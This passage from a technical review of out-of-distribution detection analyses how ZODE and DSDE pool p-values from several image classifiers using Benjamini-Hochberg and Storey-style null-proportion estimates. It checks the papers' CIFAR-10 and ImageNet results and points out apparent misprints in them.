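ZODE accepts this input as ID, although three of the detectors would have rejected it on their own. If the smallest p-value were 0.007 instead of 0.012, it would be below its threshold and ZODE would flag the input with k = 1. ZODE would also flag the input if the third p-value were 0.021 instead of 0.03. In that case k = 3, even though the two smallest p-values are still above their thresholds.

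The method takes more computation than a single detector because every new input must pass through all m networks. It also requires storing the validation scores, and larger libraries of detectors need more of them. With 100 detectors, the lowest threshold is 0.0005, but 1,000 validation inputs give p-values in steps of 0.001, so one detector could flag an input on its own only if it scored that input as more abnormal than every validation input.

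### What the rule guarantees for normal inputs

Xue and colleagues' first theorem is that ZODE accepts an ID input with probability at least 1 − α if the detectors' scores are independent. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, at or below α. When the input is ID, every alarm is false, so the share is 1 if any detector raises an alarm and 0 if none does. Its expected value is therefore the probability that ZODE rejects the input.

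The final decision depends only on whether some p-value is at or below its threshold, and statisticians call this simpler procedure Simes' test. With two independent detectors, the rule flags an ID input in one of two ways:

- Both p-values are at most α, which has probability α².
- One p-value is at most α/2 and the other is above α, which has probability 2 · (α/2) · (1 − α) = α − α².

The two probabilities add up to exactly α. Simes proved that this works for any number of independent p-values.

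In the *Supplementary Material for Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection*, the proof's formula for the probability of accepting an ID input mistakenly leaves out the requirement that the sorted p-values be in order. As a result, it gives an impossible probability of 1.85 for two detectors and α = 0.05. The theorem is still true because it follows from Simes' result.

Networks trained on the same images are unlikely to be independent, so the effect of dependence matters. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) collects the known guarantees for Simes' test and adds new ones. The table applies these guarantees to seven detectors with α = 0.05.

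| Relation between the p-values | Share of ID inputs rejected |
|---|---|
| Independent, or all identical | Exactly 5% |
| Positive regression dependence | At most 5% |
| Weak negative dependence | At most 5.6% |
| Any relation at all | At most 13.0% |

Positive regression dependence means, roughly, that a low p-value under one detector never makes low p-values under the others less likely. Under weak negative dependence, several detectors are no more likely to give low p-values together than if they were independent. The last row is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7), which some artificial combinations of p-values reach.

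According to *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008), Simes only conjectured the result for positive dependence, and others proved it later. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) extends the result to three such tests at the 5% level. *Multiple testing* (2026), a textbook treatment, says it is quite hard to find a form of dependence that breaks the test.

Positive dependence seems likely for detectors, because an unusual picture of a dog will probably get unusual scores from several networks. But nobody has proved that trained networks meet the exact condition, so Xue and colleagues also measure the TPR directly.

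### What the rule can detect

The second theorem is about outliers. Suppose that a share π of the library recognises a given outlier, and that G is the cumulative distribution of the p-values from these detectors. The other detectors treat the outlier like an ID input, so their p-values are uniform. In a very large library, the share of p-values at or below u is

F(u) = (1 − π)u + πG(u)

ZODE flags the outlier if F(u) is at least u/α for some u. With α = 0.05, this means that at least 20 times as many p-values fall below u as for a typical ID input. The theorem assumes that (1 − π) + πG′(0) is greater than 1/α, which guarantees such an excess when u is very close to zero. Under this assumption, a large enough library detects the outlier with high probability.

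This condition is hard to meet. Suppose 30% of the detectors recognise an outlier, and their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. About 34% of all p-values are then below 0.05, compared with 5% for a typical ID input. But the expression in the theorem is 0.7 + 0.3 · 20 = 6.7, well below 20, and F(u) does not reach u/α at any larger u. ZODE would accept this outlier however many detectors the library contained, because the rule requires either some very low p-values or agreement among most of the library.

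The proof also assumes that the number of detectors that recognise the outlier doesn't vary too much. That assumption fails if the networks tend to miss the same outliers, so adding near-copies of a network helps little.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Xue and colleagues tested ZODE mainly with the nearest-neighbour score. The CIFAR-10 library contains the seven networks compared earlier, and the ImageNet library contains six. The table gives the FPR in per cent. Its single network is the one with the best average, which is the ResNet-18 with the contrastive loss for CIFAR-10 and DINOv2 for ImageNet.

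| ID data | Test outliers | Best single network | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of these five | 11.03 | 3.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.8 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 29.8 | 41.7 |
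| ImageNet | Places | 38.5 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 35.7 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | Average of these four | 26.97 | 24.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the pool did better than the best of its networks on each of the six outlier sets, including iSUN, where the best network was the DenseNet at 10.9%.

On ImageNet, the improvement in the average comes almost entirely from textures. DINOv2 alone accepted about 11 percentage points fewer of the scenes in SUN and Places than the pool did. The pool in the earlier version of the paper did not include DINOv2 and had an average FPR of 28.1%, compared with 36.5% for its best member. DINOv2 alone does better than that pool. When one network is much better than the others at detecting some outliers, pooling can catch fewer of them than that network would alone, because the thresholds have to allow for the other networks' false alarms.

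In the ImageNet tests, Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that minimised each network's FPR, with one exception. This requires outliers that a builder wouldn't have, so the FPRs are optimistic, although the choice should help the single networks as well as the pool. Xue and colleagues also set α to 6.5% instead of 5% in these tests because this gave a measured TPR close to 95%, and a builder can make that adjustment with ID data alone.

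The researchers also handpicked the seven CIFAR-10 networks for good performance from a library of more than 20. The full library had a lower average FPR, 1.6%, so this selection is not a concern. Most of the improvement came from Places365, where the FPR fell from 9.9% to 0%. The full library includes three SwinV2 transformers, which on their own accept about 1% of Places365 images and almost no textures, but 20% to 62% of iSUN images. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so these networks may partly be detecting that the textures and Places365 photographs are sharper.

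Pooling also lowered the average FPR of other scoring rules on CIFAR-10. Compared with a single network, it reduced the rate from 57.7% to 37.1% for the softmax baseline, from 38.0% to 25.2% for the energy score, and from 37.9% to 21.6% for the Mahalanobis score. But the pooled Mahalanobis detector accepted 18.2% of the house numbers in SVHN, twice as many as the single detector.

### Comparing the pooling rules

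*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several pooling rules on the same seven CIFAR-10 networks, and Xue and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet. The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule divides the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which makes it valid under any dependence among the p-values. Voting flags an input when a given share of the detectors reject it. The last rule in the table flags an input when its average p-value is below α. Figures are percentages, and FPR and AUROC are averages over the outlier sets.

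| Pooling rule | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-10 FPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet TPR | ImageNet FPR | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 69.87 | 0.2 | 98.8 | 85.76 | 10.4 | 94.5 |
| Bonferroni | 95.07 | 5.7 | 98.8 | – | – | – |
| Benjamini-Hochberg (ZODE) | 94.96 | 3.8 | 99.1 | 94.71 | 24.1 | 94.6 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 98.11 | 12.5 | 99.1 | 98.23 | 42.2 | 94.2 |
| Voting, at least 50% | 99.98 | 12.1 | 99.95 | – | – | – |
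| Voting, at least 60% | 100.00 | 25.2 | 99.96 | 95.41 | 29.8 | 94.0 |
| Average p-value | – | – | – | 98.06 | 44.4 | 93.9 |

The any-alarm rule has the lowest FPR but rejects far too many normal inputs. Among the rules with a TPR near 95%, Benjamini-Hochberg has the lowest FPR. Both papers present this as evidence for building on the multiple-testing approach.

The other rules have higher TPRs, though, so their FPRs aren't directly comparable. The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with a smaller α, so the two have the same AUROC on CIFAR-10. Its FPR there is higher because it accepts 98% of ID inputs instead of 95%. With only seven detectors, it is also stricter than Bonferroni unless at least three detectors agree that an input is OOD, and Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence between the detectors.

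Voting looks much better once the comparison accounts for TPR. A detector with an AUROC of 99.95% has an FPR of at most 1% at a TPR of 95%. At that threshold, every accepted outlier ranks above the 5% of ID images that are rejected, so an FPR above 1% would lower the AUROC by more than 0.05 percentage points. If Geng and colleagues had relaxed the voting rule until it accepted 95% of ID images, it would therefore have accepted at most 1% of outliers, compared with 3.8% for Benjamini-Hochberg.

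The example with seven p-values suggests why. If the detectors are independent, only about 0.09% of ID inputs have three or more p-values at or below 0.03, so this input is very unusual. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts it, while a vote that required three alarms would flag it. On ImageNet, however, voting has a slightly lower AUROC than Benjamini-Hochberg. Agreement between detectors is strong evidence only if they don't usually make the same mistakes.

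### How independent the detectors are

Each rule's TPR is easy to calculate for seven independent detectors with α = 0.05, so the TPRs in the comparison can show whether the detectors are dependent.

| Pooling rule | TPR if independent | Reported CIFAR-10 TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 69.83 | 69.87 |
| Bonferroni | 95.11 | 95.07 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 95.00 | 94.96 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 98.07 | 98.11 |
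| Voting, at least 50% | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| Voting, at least 60% | 100.00 | 100.00 |

All six reported values are within 0.05 points of full independence. This is surprising because the seven networks were trained on the same images and six of them are ResNets.

For comparison, *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39 between detectors built on three much more varied networks. If seven detectors had normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the any-alarm rule would have a TPR of about 75.5%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point, which is too small to hide a difference of that size.

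The ImageNet results look quite different. Six independent detectors would give the any-alarm rule a TPR of 73.5% with α = 5%, or 66.8% with α = 6.5%, but the reported figure is 85.76%. Of the ID images, 4.6% were rejected by at least four of the six networks, compared with at most 0.02% expected under independence. The networks clearly tend to reject the same ID images, as we would expect when three of the six are versions of SwinV2.

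If the seven networks missed outliers independently on CIFAR-10, the any-alarm rule's FPR would be the product of their individual FPRs. For Places365 the product is 0.13%, close to the 0.14% and 0.10% that the two papers report. For iSUN the product is about 0.001%, but both papers report 0.53%, so the networks miss many of the same iSUN outliers.

The published results could still be right, since the networks could be close to independent on CIFAR-10 and Places365. Anyone rerunning the experiment should confirm that the pooled p-values belong to the same image and report the correlations between networks. If the networks are positively dependent, ZODE's TPR would probably still be at least 95%, because Simes' test allows for that, but the test doesn't protect the FPR in the same way. If the networks tended to miss the same scenes, the drop in FPR from 22.8% to 9.9% on Places365 would probably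 be smaller, and voting would probably lose some of its advantage.

Dependence may also be one reason pooling helped less on ImageNet, where it lowered the average FPR by about a tenth, compared with two thirds on CIFAR-10. The other obvious reason is that DINOv2 is strong on its own.

### Pooling scores from one network

Running many networks takes a lot of compute, so some methods pool different scores from the same network. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) computes a p-value for each channel and layer and combines them with Simes' and Fisher's tests. Xue and colleagues list its FPR as 58.2% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, compared with 18.3% for ZODE, although the two methods use different networks.

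*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) explains why adding scores can fail. Suppose two independent scores each have a standard normal distribution for ID inputs, and higher values are more abnormal. If an outlier raises the first score by 3 and lowers the second by 3, the sum doesn't change, so a test on the sum detects only 5% of such outliers at a TPR of 95%. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule detects at least 85%, because the first p-value is usually below 0.025, which is enough to flag the input. The sum would be the better test if the outlier raised both scores slightly.

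Magesh and colleagues pool up to 11 scores: Mahalanobis scores from several layers, similar scores based on correlations between features, and the energy score. Because these scores all come from the same network and input, they don't rely on positive dependence and instead use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which they tighten slightly to allow for errors in the estimated p-values. With this correction, they can guarantee the false-alarm rate for the builder's particular validation set, at a chosen level of confidence, as long as that set is large enough. Many earlier guarantees hold only on average over all possible validation sets.

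Pooling the scores gave much steadier results. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a TPR of 90%, the energy score caught between 42% and 97% of the outliers, depending on the set, while the pooled test caught between 95% and 98%. Adding more scores didn't always help, though. On three of the four sets, leaving out the feature-correlation scores improved detection by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also combines several scoring rules and adds feature truncation, which limits extreme activations. It reports better results on both near and far outliers than earlier methods that work on an already trained network.

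### Setting the threshold on the pooled score

Bhuyan's method, EncMin2L, avoids most of the difficulty with dependence. For each of three pretrained networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50), it fits models of the density of the ID features and converts a new input's estimated density into a p-value. It then corrects the p-values to put them on the same scale and takes the smallest as the pooled score. Bhuyan computes this score for held-out ID images and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. These scores already reflect any dependence between the networks, so the threshold doesn't need a separate correction. The same procedure could set the threshold for any other pooling rule.

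The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 pictures altered by blur, noise and similar changes, and Bhuyan counts them as outliers.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| Pooled | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |

The pool is never the best detector, but it is always close to the best, while each single network does badly on at least one set. Pooling is therefore useful to a builder who doesn't know which outliers to expect.

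Bhuyan also proves that the pool catches at least as many outliers as any of its members at the same threshold. But the pool needs a lower threshold than a single detector to keep the same TPR, so this doesn't guarantee a lower FPR. At a TPR of 95%, the pool accepts 30.9% of SVHN's house numbers, while CLIP alone accepts 13.9%. The gap in AUROC is wider when CIFAR-100 is the ID data, with the pool at 80.6% on SVHN and CLIP at 90.3%.

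Removing a network can therefore improve the pool. Without the ResNet-50, the AUROC rises by about one point on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, but it falls from 96.1% to 83.4% on corrupted images. Whether to keep the ResNet-50 in the library depends on how likely corrupted images are in deployment, which can't be estimated from the ID data.

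## Estimating what proportion of detectors find an input unusual

In the example with seven p-values, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule accepted the input even though three detectors found it unusual. The rule's thresholds allow for false alarms from all seven detectors, which is right for an ID input but stricter than necessary when some detectors correctly find the input unusual. DSDE, the method Geng and colleagues propose, estimates for each input how many detectors do not find it unusual, and relaxes the thresholds if that number is low.

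It estimates the null proportion π0, the share of detectors in the library for which a given input looks ID. Because π0 describes one input across many detectors, it is unrelated to the share of outliers in a batch of inputs.

### A mix of two kinds of p-value

Geng and colleagues describe the p-values of one input with the same mixture that Xue and colleagues used in their theorem about outliers. A share π0 of the detectors gives uniform p-values, and the rest give p-values from an unknown distribution F₁ concentrated near zero, so the share at or below x is

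F(x) = π0 · x + (1 − π0) · F₁(x)

For an ID input π0 is 1, and for an outlier that every detector recognises it is 0.

Statisticians built this model for studies in which each p-value tests a different hypothesis, such as whether one of thousands of genes behaves differently in two conditions, and only some of the hypotheses are true. The seven p-values from a model library all test the same hypothesis, that the input comes from the training distribution. For an outlier, that hypothesis is false, so the null proportion is the share of detectors that respond as if it were true. The p-values of those detectors need not be uniform. An outlier that looks like a very typical ID image could get p-values of 0.8 or 0.9 from all of them.

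### Storey's estimate

Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, estimates π0 from the large p-values, because few of them come from F₁. Pick a cutoff λ. Of the m p-values, about π0 · m · (1 − λ) should be uniform ones above λ. If almost no others are that large, we can set this equal to the observed count and solve for π0:

π̂0 = (number of p-values above λ) / (m · (1 − λ))

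In the example, the p-values are 0.012, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With λ = 0.5, two of them lie above the cutoff, while 3.5 would be expected there if the p-values were uniformly distributed. The estimate is 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

The formula is older than its usual name. *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) traces it to a 1982 paper by Schweder and Spjøtvoll.

The estimate tends to be too high, because some detectors that recognise the outlier may still give p-values above λ. Its expected value is

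π0 + (1 − π0) · (1 − F₁(λ)) / (1 − λ)

The second term is the bias. It disappears if no p-value from F₁ can exceed λ, as *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) points out, and it usually shrinks as λ rises. But a higher λ leaves fewer p-values to count, so the estimate varies more. For an ID input and independent detectors, its standard deviation is √(λ / (m(1 − λ))). With seven detectors, that is 0.09 at λ = 0.05, 0.38 at λ = 0.5 and 1.13 at λ = 0.9. The true proportion lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate at λ = 0.9 is useless.

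The estimate in the example is just as unstable. It is 0.60 at λ = 0.05, 0.57 at λ = 0.5, 0.95 at λ = 0.85 and 0 at λ = 0.95, where no p-values are above the cutoff.

### From the estimate to a decision

Suppose we flag every detector whose p-value is at or below 0.03. If π0 is 0.57, four of the seven detectors see nothing unusual, and each has a 3% chance of falling below the cutoff anyway. We therefore expect 0.12 false alarms among the three detectors flagged, an estimated false discovery rate of 4%. In general, the estimate at the j-th smallest p-value is

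π̂0 · m · p₍ⱼ₎ / j

Storey defines the q-value of a p-value as the lowest false discovery rate at any cutoff that includes it. DSDE lists the detectors whose q-values are at or below α, and flags the input if there is at least one. When π̂0 = 1, this is exactly the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at level α. Storey shows that a smaller estimate gives the same rule at level α/π̂0.

The table gives the estimated rates for the example. Its last column uses 0.59, the estimate that DSDE's own choice of λ produces.

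| Rank j | p-value | π̂0 = 1 | π̂0 = 0.57 | π̂0 = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.320 | 0.330 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.514 | 0.530 |

Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the input because its lowest rate is 0.07. Either estimate brings the first three rates below 0.05, so the input is now flagged and the flag is attributed to three detectors. Any estimate up to 0.71 would have given the same result.

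A q-value of 0.04 means that an estimated 4% of the flagged detectors are wrong. It doesn't mean that the input has a 4% chance of being ID, because if the input is ID, all of the flagged detectors are wrong.

Estimating π0 affects which outliers a large library can catch. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the detectors that recognise an outlier give it p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg at α = 0.05 flags the outlier only if every detector in the library recognises it. With a good estimate of π0, about half of them are enough, so the 30% in that example are still too few.

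In Storey's simulations, too, the benefit is large only when most of the hypotheses are false. Storey ran 1,000 tests and rejected every p-value up to 0.001. When a tenth of the hypotheses were true, this rule rejected 13.8% of the false ones, compared with 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg at the same estimated error rate. When nine tenths were true, the figures were 13.7% and 13.3%.

### Letting the p-values choose λ

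Statisticians don't agree on the best λ. Geng and colleagues choose theirs using the method in *A Change-Point Approach to Estimating the Proportion of False Null Hypotheses* (Kostic and Fryzlewicz, 2023). If we plot the sorted p-values against their rank, those from F₁ form a nearly flat stretch at the start, and the uniform ones then climb in a roughly straight line. The point where the slope changes is a natural place to put λ, since most p-values beyond it are uniform.

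The rule for finding this rank is called DOS, for "difference of slopes". For each rank i up to m/2, it compares the climb from rank i to rank 2i with the climb from zero to rank i:

d(i) = (p₍₂ᵢ₎ − 2p₍ᵢ₎) / i^β

With β = 1 this is exactly the difference between the two slopes. The rank k with the largest d(i) is the change-point, and its p-value becomes λ. In the example:

- d(1) = 0.02 − 0.024 = −0.004
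- d(2) = (0.06 − 0.04)/2 = 0.01
- d(3) = (0.6 − 0.06)/3 = 0.18

So k = 3 and λ = 0.03. Four of the seven p-values lie above λ, and Storey's formula gives (4/7)/0.97, or 0.59.

Geng and colleagues print a different formula at this step. Their equation for the estimate is the product (1 − k/m)(1 − p₍ₖ₎), while Storey's formula implies the quotient

π̂0 = (1 − k/m) / (1 − p₍ₖ₎)

The product must be a misprint for a quotient. Kostic and Fryzlewicz estimate the share of false hypotheses as (k/m − p₍ₖ₎)/(1 − p₍ₖ₎), so the estimated share of true ones is (1 − k/m)/(1 − p₍ₖ₎). Geng and colleagues also describe the step as inserting p₍ₖ₎ into Storey's formula, which gives the same quotient.

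The two versions barely differ in the example because p₍₃₎ is so small (the product is 0.55), but they differ a lot for ID inputs. If k = 3 and the third p-value is 0.375, its average for an ID input, the quotient is 0.91 and the product is 0.36. Implementing the printed equation would relax the thresholds by at least 40% for every input and, with independent detectors, would reject at least 7% of ID inputs.

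With a library of seven detectors, k is always 2 or 3, because Geng and colleagues require i to be at least 2 and i can't exceed 3.5. The estimate therefore never falls below 4/7, even if all seven p-values are 0.001. For this reason, Kostic and Fryzlewicz call their method unsuitable when most of the hypotheses are false. The limit matters less than it might seem in a detector, because Benjamini-Hochberg already flags an outlier that most of the library recognises. It also usefully prevents DSDE from running Benjamini-Hochberg at a level above 0.05 · 7/4, or 8.75%.

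β affects how soon the rule places the change-point. Kostic and Fryzlewicz found that β = 1 gives more cautious estimates and works better when few hypotheses are false, while β = ½ works better when many are false but only weakly so. They suggest starting with β = 1 and switching to ½ if the estimated share of false hypotheses exceeds 1/√m. Geng and colleagues use β = 1 throughout.

Kostic and Fryzlewicz compared DOS with a fixed λ of 0.5 in simulations, measuring the error in the estimated number of false hypotheses. With 1,000 p-values, 50 of them false, the root-mean-square error was 12 for DOS with β = 1 and 29 for λ = 0.5. In the smallest simulation, with 50 p-values, five of them false, the errors were 2.9 and 5.7. DOS was again more accurate, but an error of 2.9 is large when the right answer is 5, and a library of seven detectors provides far less data for the estimate.

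### What the estimate costs on normal inputs

Adaptive procedures, which estimate the proportion π0 of true null hypotheses, are well justified in their original setting. *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (Blanchard and Roquain, 2007) explains that Benjamini-Hochberg at level α has a false discovery rate of π0 · α when the p-values are independent and exactly uniform under the null. If half the hypotheses are false, the rate is only α/2, so an adaptive procedure can reject more hypotheses while keeping the rate within α.

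An out-of-distribution detector can raise false alarms only on in-distribution (ID) inputs. For these inputs π0 is 1, so any estimate below 1 raises the chance of rejecting them. The estimate can also exceed 1, which tightens the thresholds, but overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out.

The table gives the percentage of ID inputs that each version rejects with seven detectors and α = 0.05, both when the detectors are independent and when they all give the same p-value.

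| Estimate of π0 | Independent | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 1) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Storey, λ = 0.5 | 7.7 | 50.0 |
| Storey, λ = 0.5, with one added to the count | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Storey, λ = 0.05 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| DOS, as in DSDE | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The 50% arises because either all of the p-values from identical detectors are above 0.5 or none are. When none are, the estimate is 0, every q-value is 0, and the rule flags the input. Real detectors fall somewhere between the two columns.

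Adding one to the count of large p-values is a standard correction, and with independent detectors it restores the guarantee. But it raises the estimate in the example from 0.57 to 0.86, above the 0.71 needed, so the input passes again. Lowering α to about 3.9%, where DOS would reject 5% of ID inputs, also lets the input pass, because its lowest q-value is 4.1%. The example is therefore flagged only because DSDE rejects more ID inputs than Benjamini-Hochberg does. The estimate is useful only if it loosens the thresholds more for outliers than for ID inputs, and one example isn't enough to tell whether it does.

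The column for identical detectors matches the results of statisticians' simulations. Blanchard and Roquain describe λ = 0.5, the usual default, as very unstable when the p-values are dependent, and found that setting λ equal to α worked best overall. *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related error rate, the chance that the weakest rejection is false. With 64 strongly correlated p-values, λ = 0.5 failed to control this rate, while setting λ to the target level performed well at every correlation. A builder who wants a simple, fairly safe version of DSDE could use λ = 0.05, which also flags the example.

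DOS is more accurate than λ = 0.5 when the p-values are dependent, but dependence still increases its error substantially. Kostic and Fryzlewicz simulated 100 p-values with ten false hypotheses. When they raised the correlation between the test statistics from 0 to 0.5, the error in the estimated number of false hypotheses rose from 4.0 to 15.7 for DOS and from 8.3 to 36.0 for λ = 0.5. In a separate test with 100 p-values, a version of DOS that chooses β automatically had a false discovery rate slightly above the 5% target even when the p-values were independent.

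In Storey's simulations with 1,000 tests, the best fixed λ was between 0.7 and 0.95 when some of the hypotheses were false. When all of them were true, as they are for an ID input, the best λ was 0, which always gives an estimate of 1 and leaves the Benjamini-Hochberg rule unchanged.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geng and colleagues tested DSDE with the nearest-neighbour score on the same seven networks as Xue and colleagues. DSDE reduced average FPR to 3.31%, from 11.06% for the best single network. Pooling with Benjamini-Hochberg alone reduced it to 3.83%, so estimating π0 accounts for about half a percentage point of the 7.75-point reduction.

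The half-point drop in average FPR removes a seventh of the errors that remain after pooling. The FPR fell on all five outlier sets, and more than 60% of the total reduction came from Places365, where it fell from 9.9% to 8.3%. The average AUROC rose only from 99.12% to 99.18%, well below the 99.95% of a simple vote among the same detectors.

The value of the gain also depends on how many more ID inputs DSDE wrongly rejects. The reported TPR falls only from 94.96% to 94.91%, which would mean almost no extra rejections. But the other pooling rules that Geng and colleagues tested had the TPRs we would expect from independent detectors, and independent detectors would give DSDE a TPR of about 93.6%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so chance can't explain the difference. Dependence between the detectors doesn't obviously explain it either,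 since identical detectors would give an even lower TPR of 92%. The experiment probably used some setting that the paper doesn't describe.

This matters because relaxing the plain Benjamini-Hochberg rule would lower its FPR too. Judging by its FPR at the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli level, the plain rule would reach an FPR of 3.31% at a TPR of roughly 94.3%. If DSDE's true TPR were 93.6%, a slightly higher α could have given at least as good a result without estimating π0. Setting both thresholds on held-out ID images, so that both methods accept exactly 95% of them, would settle whether estimating π0 helps.

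The paper also reports an improvement from 20.74% to 3.31% over the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector. The first figure is a copying error. It is the result for house numbers alone, while the average over all five outlier sets is 22.14%, so the improvement is slightly larger than stated. However, both of these baseline figures are averages over the seven networks in the library, so the paper is comparing DSDE with a typical network, not the best one.

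DSDE also works with other scores. Its average FPR was 34.9% with the softmax baseline and 22.3% with the energy score, compared with 37.1% and 25.2% in Xue and colleagues' experiments with pooling alone. If the experiments are comparable, the estimate helps more in absolute terms when the detectors are weaker. With ODIN, DSDE lowered the average FPR from 42.0% to 15.4%. But with the energy score, it did worse than the ordinary detector on iSUN, with an FPR of 13.9% compared with 11.1%.

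### CIFAR-100 and a larger library

For CIFAR-100, Geng and colleagues used six networks, leaving out the one with the contrastive loss. The table compares the best single network, the DenseNet, with DSDE, in per cent.

| Test outliers | DenseNet FPR | DSDE FPR | DenseNet AUROC | DSDE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.7 | 34.2 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| LSUN | 53.5 | 52.2 | 83.8 | 81.9 |
| iSUN | 37.6 | 37.2 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
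| Textures | 26.1 | 14.4 | 93.9 | 97.4 |
| Places365 | 87.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Average | 48.75 | 41.28 | 86.0 | 89.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from textures and Places365. On LSUN and iSUN, the FPR is slightly lower but the AUROC is worse, so the DenseNet separates these outliers better across all thresholds taken together.

The paper gives two TPRs for the same experiment, 94.62% in one table and 94.96% in another, with identical FPRs. If the lower figure is right, DSDE had a slightly easier task than the DenseNet, whose TPR was 95%. That could explain its 0.4-point lead on iSUN, but not its 19-point lead on Places365. Geng and colleagues don't report a result for pooling alone on CIFAR-100, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the estimate.

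A larger library should help DSDE, since more p-values allow a better estimate. Geng and colleagues added more networks, including three SwinV2 transformers, to the seven they used for CIFAR-10. They write that they added eight, but they name eleven and give the total as 18. One of DSDE's settings was 2/7 for the seven networks and is 2/15 for the larger library, which would fit a total of 15.

| Test outliers | FPR, seven networks | FPR, larger library |
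|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| LSUN | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| iSUN | 4.89 | 4.13 |
| Textures | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Places365 | 8.26 | 0.00 |
| Average | 3.31 | 1.17 |

The reported TPR was 94.85%. As in the CIFAR-10 comparison, most of the gain probably comes from the networks themselves, because Xue and colleagues reached an average of 1.6% with a similarly enlarged library and without estimating π0.

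The small loss on LSUN is what we would expect if the new networks add little there. Expanding the library to 18 networks lowers the strictest Benjamini-Hochberg threshold from 0.0071 to 0.0028. An outlier that only one or two of the original networks recognise therefore needs a smaller p-value to be caught, and an estimate of π0 close to 1 does nothing to relax the threshold.

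## Estimating the share of outliers in unlabelled data

After deployment, a builder has access to the inputs the detector receives in use, which no benchmark can supply. These inputs are unlabelled and most are probably normal, but any outliers among them are the kind the detector has to catch. Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility results assume that the learner has no such data.

The usual model treats these inputs as a mixture,

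P_mix = (1 − ρ) · P_in + ρ · P_out

where P_in is the distribution of ID inputs, P_out is the distribution of outliers, and ρ is the outlier share, a different quantity from DSDE's π0.

### Finding the miss rate by subtraction

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% receives 10,000 unlabelled inputs and flags 1,200 of them as outliers. If ρ is 10%, the batch contains 9,000 ID inputs, which should cause about 450 false alarms. The other 750 alarms must come from the 1,000 outliers, so the detector misses 25% of them. The builder can therefore estimate the FPR at 25% without labelling any of the inputs. ID data alone could not provide this estimate.

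The answer depends heavily on ρ, though.

| Assumed ρ | Outliers in the batch | False alarms | Outliers flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 737 | 463 | 737 | 0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 750 | 25% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 800 | 60% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 950 | 81% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 88% |

If ρ were below 7.4%, the batch would contain too few outliers to account for the alarms. Every value from 7.4% to 100% fits the data.

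Repeating the subtraction at every threshold gives the whole distribution of the outliers' scores. It also works for densities. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, train a network to tell ID inputs from an unlabelled mixture, which gives an estimate of p_mix(x)/p_in(x). They then convert this into the ratio they need:

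p_out(x) / p_in(x) = (1/ρ) · [ p_mix(x) / p_in(x) − (1 − ρ) ]

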